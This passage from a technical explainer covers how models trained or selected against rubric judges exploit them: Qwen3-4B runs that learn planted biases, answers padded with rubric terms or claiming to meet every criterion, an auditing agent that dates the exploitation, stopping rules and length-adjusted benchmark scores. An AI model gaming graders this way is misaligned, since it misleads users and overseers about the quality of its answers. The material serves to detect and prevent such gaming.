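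They trained Qwen3-4B on either medical conversations or instruction-following prompts, with one of four traits in each run. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the bonus had raised the average reward by a set amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers had the trait. Because these thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common starting step. The table also gives the full range of starting steps and an auditing agent's estimate.

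| Planted preference | Task | Start of exploitation | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Medical | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Certain words | Medical | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| A certain layout | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
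| Warm tone | Instructions | Never | – | – |
| A certain layout | Medical | Never | – | – |

The researchers suggest that the last two traits were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across them, and that longer training might have changed this. The self-praise runs support their caution, because a developer who stopped checking them at step 400 would have thought both judges were safe.

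Wang and colleagues could partly explain the order in which exploitation began using data from the first 60 steps. For each run, they divided the odds that a successful answer had the trait by the odds that an unsuccessful answer had it. This ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 in the three runs where exploitation began by step 116. It was 0.86 for layout and below 0.6 for self-praise, which was therefore more common in unsuccessful answers. When a trait often appears in good answers, it gets rewarded along with them, and the policy produces it more often. Six runs are a small sample, but a developer can use the same calculation to decide which traits to watch.

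Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In every run except the one with a planted layout, the trait became at least 40 percent more common within 100 steps. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent prevalence, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. Qwen3-4B produced the layout only 66 percent of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other traits.

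The planted biases also hurt performance. Training without a bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the three medical runs with exploited biases ended between 36.1 and 44.4. On Arena-Hard, two of those three models scored about the same as the model trained without a bias, so a general chat benchmark would not have shown the damage in those two.

### How well an auditing agent found the start

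The auditing agent is a language model with tools for analysing training logs. It received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the score without the bonus or any description of the bias. It compared early and late answers, picked out a possible shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared at different training steps and then narrowed the search.

The best version raised an alarm in all six runs. Four of its estimates fell inside the researchers' range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early, a total error of 11 steps. General coding agents also raised an alarm every time, but their total errors ranged from 80 to 329 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing them across time, missed the problem in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores did not help. The agent therefore seems to do better because it compares checkpoints,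 which a person can also do. In an earlier trial, an agent that looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints dated the problem to step 631 instead of step 116.

An audit by the best agent cost about five cents, but these results don't show that it would have warned a developer in time. It read complete logs after training, including the late answers, in which the shortcut was obvious. Wang and colleagues also report no results for the two runs without exploitation, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The agent was less reliable at diagnosing the problem than at identifying when it began. In the medical run with planted words, it labelled the problem as growing length, although its evidence included the planted wording.

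Real judges have many weaknesses at once, and the point in training when a model starts exploiting them varies widely. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which half the runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers within about 170 steps. In others, the training score and the true reward diverged near steps 250 and 450. They also cite a case in which exploitation appeared, receded and then took over, so one good reading after an alarm isn't enough to end an investigation.

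### A stopping rule

A single low reading can be chance. The table gives later scores from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge, in percent.

| Step | Reference panel | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 |
| 400 | 36.5 | 28.0 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 |

The panel's score dipped at step 300 and recovered fully at step 350, so the peak was a plateau about 100 steps long. A developer who waited for two low readings in a row would have stopped at step 450 and gone back to a saved checkpoint. Waiting would have used some extra computing time but not reduced quality. The HealthBench score, which came from a different grader, also declined. By step 450 the model had lost about 19 percent of its earlier gain according to these figures, although the researchers put the loss at 25 percent.

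No study has tested a complete stopping rule for rubric training, but the evidence supports one along these lines:

- Before training, use the repeated gradings of the untrained model to set a margin for chance. Decide how many points the model may lose on the held-out criteria.
- Pause as soon as the held-out score falls by more than that, or the untrained model clearly wins the rubric-free comparison. This applies even if both judges' rubric scores are rising.
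- Pause if the reference score is below its best by more than the margin for two checks in a row while the training score rises.
- Treat a jump in length, a rising exploitation rate or a widening self-internalization gap as a reason to run an extra check at once. None of them is enough to end a run.
- After a pause, go back to the last checkpoint that passed every test. Change the judge or the rubric before continuing, since the same reward will probably lead to the same place.

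A run should also end when every score has been flat for several checks, because further training adds risk without visible gain. The final test still needs criteria that were not used in these decisions.

### Reading a log

Suppose a developer has trained a medical model for 250 steps and has the following log. The scores varied by up to 2 points when grading was repeated, and the developer had decided to accept a loss of 5 points on the held-out criteria.

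| Step | Training judge | Reference judge | Gap | New credits rejected | Held-out criteria | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 | 10 | – | 54 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 44 | 32 | 12 | 30% | 53 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 52 | 37 | 15 | 38% | 51 | 3,000 |
| 150 | 58 | 39 | 19 | 47% | 47 | 3,500 |
| 200 | 63 | 36 | 27 | 58% | 43 | 3,800 |
| 250 | 67 | 34 | 33 | 66% | 40 | 4,100 |

The training judge's scores rise steadily. The reference score peaked at step 150 and then fell by 3 and 5 points, both more than chance would explain, so under the rule for the reference score, training should pause at step 250. The initial 10-point gap between the two scores could have been ordinary leniency by the training judge. But if the judge's error rates had stayed fixed, the gap would have narrowed as the reference score rose. Instead, it had already widened by 5 points at step 100.

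Length has doubled, which could mean padding or useful detail. The drop in the held-out score suggests padding or some other fault that the rubric doesn't penalise. The held-out score was already down 7 points by step 150, when the reference score peaked, so the developer should have paused there instead of 100 steps later. Going back to step 150 now would undo the decline in the reference score but only half of the 14-point drop in the held-out score.

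Step 100 is the last checkpoint within the limit; the held-out score had fallen 3 points by then. Before resuming from it, the developer should read a sample of the rejected credits from step 250 and have a second reference judge grade the answers from steps 150 and 250. If the second judge's scores also decline, the training judge probably needs replacing. The rubric needs work either way, because the held-out score was falling while the first reference judge's scores were still rising.

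## Choosing answers, checkpoints and models by rubric score

A developer who never trains against a rubric can still narrow a model's outputs by using the rubric to choose among them. Suppose 90 percent of a model's replies to the headache question resemble Answer A, which sends the person to hospital. The other 10 percent resemble Answer B, which leaves out the referral but scores 62 percent to A's 38. If the developer samples 16 replies and sends the one with the highest score, the person gets a reply like A only if all 16 resemble A, which happens about 19 percent of the time ($0.9^{16}$). The share of people who miss the referral therefore rises from 10 percent to about 81 percent, with no change to the model.

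Developers also use rubric scores to choose among checkpoints, prompts and models. They have fewer candidates to choose from than when selecting answers, but each choice affects every later answer.

### How far best-of-n selection moves the answers

Rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by rubric score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a particular answer. That answer wins if it is among the $n$ samples and the other $n-1$ all score lower, so selection makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With 16 samples, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the model's original distribution:

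$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The shift, measured with natural logarithms, is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 3.2 nats for 64. It grows slowly, so reaching twice the 16-sample shift requires about 106 samples.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Answers scored with a rubric often do, and ties make the shift smaller. In the headache example, where every reply gets one of two scores, choosing from 16 replies shifts the distribution by 1.4 nats.

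Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled answers can make any given answer at most $n$ times as likely, so a trick that the model almost never produces will rarely be chosen. Training has no such limit, because each update changes which answers the model samples next.

### Judge error in the winning score

The highest of many scores is usually too high, even if the judge is right on average. Suppose a perfect judge's scores for a model's answers would have a standard deviation of 8 points. The real judge adds random errors with a standard deviation of 6, so its scores have a standard deviation of 10. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, an answer that the judge scores 10 points above average is typically only 6.4 points above it.

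| Answers sampled | Winner's average score | What a perfect judge would give it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 67.7 | 61.3 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 8.4 |

More samples still lead to better answers here, but the improvement is smaller than the rise in scores. Grading the selected answer again would give a fair estimate of its score, because the error in the new grade is unrelated to its selection.

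Errors that depend on the content of the answer are more harmful. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers contain nothing but a claim to have met every criterion, the judge gives those full marks, and no other answer scores as high. With one sample, the user gets one of these answers 2 percent of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples raises this to 28 percent, and choosing from 64 raises it to 73 percent. Grading the winner again with the same judge would repeat the mistake.

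Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell as they selected answers more heavily with a learned reward model, and a rubric could produce the same curve. Light selection doesn't have to do damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained on the best of six answers by rubric score improved on the physicians' criteria. To isolate the effect of selection, a developer would have to compare that model with one trained on a random answer from each six.

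A developer can test selection by rubric score without training a model. For each of 300 prompts, the developer samples 64 answers and picks the highest-scoring one from the first 4, from the first 16 and from all 64. A judge who hasn't seen the rubric then compares each pick with a random answer from the same 64. If the picks from 16 do better than the picks from 64, the developer should stop at 16. In the headache example, even the picks from 4 would do worse than a random answer, which would show that the rubric is unfit for selection.

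### Choosing checkpoints and prompts

The same arithmetic applies to average scores. Suppose a run produces 20 equally good checkpoints, and each average score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, so a developer who reports it will claim progress that didn't happen. Testing all the checkpoints on the same prompts reduces this effect by making their errors similar, but it doesn't help if the winning checkpoint is better only on those prompts.

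Changing a prompt takes little work, so a developer can try dozens. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system that they revised repeatedly against HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark of 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. The system, also called MDIA, uses Google's Gemini models without further training. One step gathers evidence, another routes the case to a general or specialist prompt, and later steps write and check the answer.

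One change to the instructions appeared to gain 3.4 points on a preview of 50 cases. On all 525 cases, it lost 2.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 2.7 with GPT-5.4. The standard error on 50 cases was about 7 points, so the preview could hardly have detected an effect of that size. A switch to a newer Gemini model looked 3.1 points better on 128 cases but was 1.65 points worse on the full set. Cruz and Rey-Blanco now run all 525 cases before they adopt a change.

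### Revising a system against one benchmark

Running all 525 cases avoids the problem of small samples, but the system can still be fitted to those cases. MDIA's score under GPT-5.4 rose from 51.5 to 62.7 between versions 1.0.27 and 1.0.53, far more than chance would explain. Some of the rise came from a real repair. Earlier tests had passed only the user's last message to the system, although 115 of the cases include follow-up questions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute about 6 points to passing the whole conversation.

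Other changes drew on the benchmark cases themselves. The developers chose three specialties to get their own prompts based on where the system lost points. The safety instructions include facts about dental care after chemoradiotherapy and about antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, two subjects that also appear in the paper's examples of rubric requirements the system failed to meet. Such facts may help real patients, but a higher score on the same cases can't show how well the system handles cases its developers haven't studied.

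MDIA scored 3.7 points higher than ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's best published system on the benchmark. MDIA's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the score of OpenAI's system is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the 95 percent margin on the difference is about plus or minus 6 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco call the lead directional rather than decisive. They also don't know whether OpenAI's test passed the whole conversation to its system, and that choice alone could change a score by more than 3.7 points.

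In the last revision, the developers told the system to aim for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut verbosity but never content, because HealthBench Professional takes points off for answers above 2,000 characters. They chose this target after comparing length with score on the same 525 cases.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 | −1,594 |
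| Score, GPT-5.4 as judge | 61.66 | 62.72 | +1.06 |
| Score, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 67.71 | 65.85 | −1.86 |

The paper's tables and discussion both show a fall under Gemini, although a footnote gives the change as a rise. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gain under GPT-5.4 mainly to a smaller length penalty. Cutting 1,594 characters reduces that penalty by about 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1 points. If the reported scores include the penalty, the shorter answers lost about 3.6 points of rubric credit.

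That conflicts with the paper's claim that answers lost no rubric content under the cap. Its evidence is that the number of cases scoring zero fell from 83 to 80, which doesn't rule out smaller losses on the other cases. It's also unclear whether the scores include the penalty, because the paper's scoring formula leaves it out. If they don't, the penalty can't explain the gain, and the two judges disagreed about whether the shorter answers were better.

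### How length-adjusted scoring works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty. Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a developer can raise a HealthBench score by making answers longer without making them more useful or safer. To estimate how much length is worth, the company ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measured how scores rose with length. It then subtracts that amount from every model's score:

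$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,\frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score out of 100, $\ell$ is the length of the final answer in characters, and $c$ is the penalty for each extra 500 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and a shorter one gains points. The value of $c$ is 2.99 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional.

On the consensus criteria, the physicians' set that the ProRubric researchers kept out of training, $c$ is only 0.20. This fits the earlier argument that a model can't easily meet those criteria by adding material. But OpenAI's models already score around 95 on them, so longer answers couldn't raise the score much anyway.

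The adjustment changes the order of OpenAI's own models on HealthBench.

| Model | Average length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

Before the adjustment, the models rank in the same order by score as by length. After it, GPT-5.1 drops from first to last. A developer who chose by the unadjusted score would have picked GPT-5.1, whose answers are by far the longest.

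OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published 12 days later, used the same penalties, and some models gained points. GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1,724 characters on HealthBench, and its score rose from 47.9 to 49.6. That put it level with GPT-5.1 Instant, which had led by 2.9 points before the adjustment. Both cards list the adjusted score, the original score and the average length together, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the results.

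### What the adjustment assumes

Using one value of $c$ for every model assumes that all their scores rise with length at the same rate. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested a similar method on a Chinese medical benchmark. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to about 400 cases and fitted a line to each model's scores.

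On cases with a clearly stated question, the score rose by 4.0 points per 500 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 2.1 for Qwen3.8-Max. The 95 percent intervals overlap slightly, so the true difference may be smaller. On cases built from laboratory reports, the increases were closer, at 2.6 and 2.9 points respectively. These values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because 500 Chinese characters hold more content than 500 English ones.

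A developer can check how much a ranking depends on $c$. If model 1 scores higher and writes longer answers than model 2, the two tie when

$$c = 500\,\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\ell_1 - \ell_2}$$

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 would tie if the length adjustment were 1.5 points per 500 characters, about half of OpenAI's value, so GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.1 after the adjustment is fairly safe. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would tie at 4.0 points, a third above OpenAI's value. The steepest slope that Zhao and colleagues found was 38 percent above their average. If the slope varies as much among OpenAI's models, the order of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

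Adjusting for length may change rankings little when models differ less in length or more in score. Zhao and colleagues applied their average slope to ten models. The order stayed the same on the laboratory cases and changed only slightly on the other cases, where Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. They call this a sensitivity analysis and say it does not remove the influence of length.

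One reason is that an instruction to write in detail changes content as well as length. If the extra text includes a warning that patients need, the credit for that warning becomes part of the slope. The adjustment then subtracts the usual credit for extra text, whether or not the text deserved it.

### What a length penalty can't catch

A linear length penalty deducts the same amount for every character. In the headache example, suppose a reply adds "Don't drive yourself; ask someone to take you or call an ambulance." If no criterion covers that advice, the sentence lowers the score by about 0.4 points at HealthBench's rate, as much as padding of the same length would. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the penalty can apply to references, caveats and contraindications. They suggest that clinicians check how quality changes with length, and that the penalty exclude references and supplementary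 material that make an answer easier to verify.

The bonus for short answers has a similar problem, because it can favour a model that leaves out needed detail over one that includes it. Taken literally, the formula gives even a blank reply 12 points on HealthBench.

The penalty also does little against tricks that take few words. In the ProRubric audit, naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the score of medical answers by 7.3 points. If the addition took 50 characters, HealthBench's penalty would remove only 0.3 of those points. A developer who selects for the adjusted score may therefore get terse answers full of rubric terms. Short headings, disclaimers and false claims can also earn credit.

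Comparing models at equal length avoids relying on a slope of score against length estimated from other models. The developer runs each candidate at three verbosity settings, plots its score against length and reads off the score at the length users need. This takes three times as many answers and doesn't show whether the content is right.

### Rules for selection

These rules apply to answers, checkpoints, prompts and models, except where they name one.

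- Decide how many candidates to compare before scoring any of them, and keep a record of those that lose. For best-of-n selection, use the rubric-free test above to set the number, and start with 4 or 8.
- Remove candidates that fail an essential criterion before ranking the rest. In the headache example, a reply without a referral should never reach the ranking.
- Score the leading candidates on a second set of criteria, written by people who haven't seen the first. Use a different judge as well.
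- Treat scores within the margin of error as ties. Break them with the second set of criteria and, if that also ties, choose the shorter answer or the model that writes shorter answers.
- Reduce the field to about three finalists and compare them without a rubric. Include the current model, even if its rubric score is low, because the finalists may all share a fault that the rubric rewards. Three finalists and the current model make six pairs, which need 3,600 verdicts for 300 prompts in both orders. Comparing 20 candidates this way would take 114,000.
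- Keep a final set of cases that nobody uses for revision or selection, and run it once on the winner and the current model. If the result leads to another revision, the next final test needs new cases.

When cases are scarce, setting some aside for a final test makes scores less precise. If a developer split HealthBench Professional into equal parts for revision, selection and the final test, each part would have 175 cases, and the standard error of a score like MDIA's would rise from 2.3 to about 4 points. It may be better to use the public benchmark for revision and selection, and to write new cases for the final test. The new cases can also come from the people the system will serve, whose questions may differ from the benchmark's.
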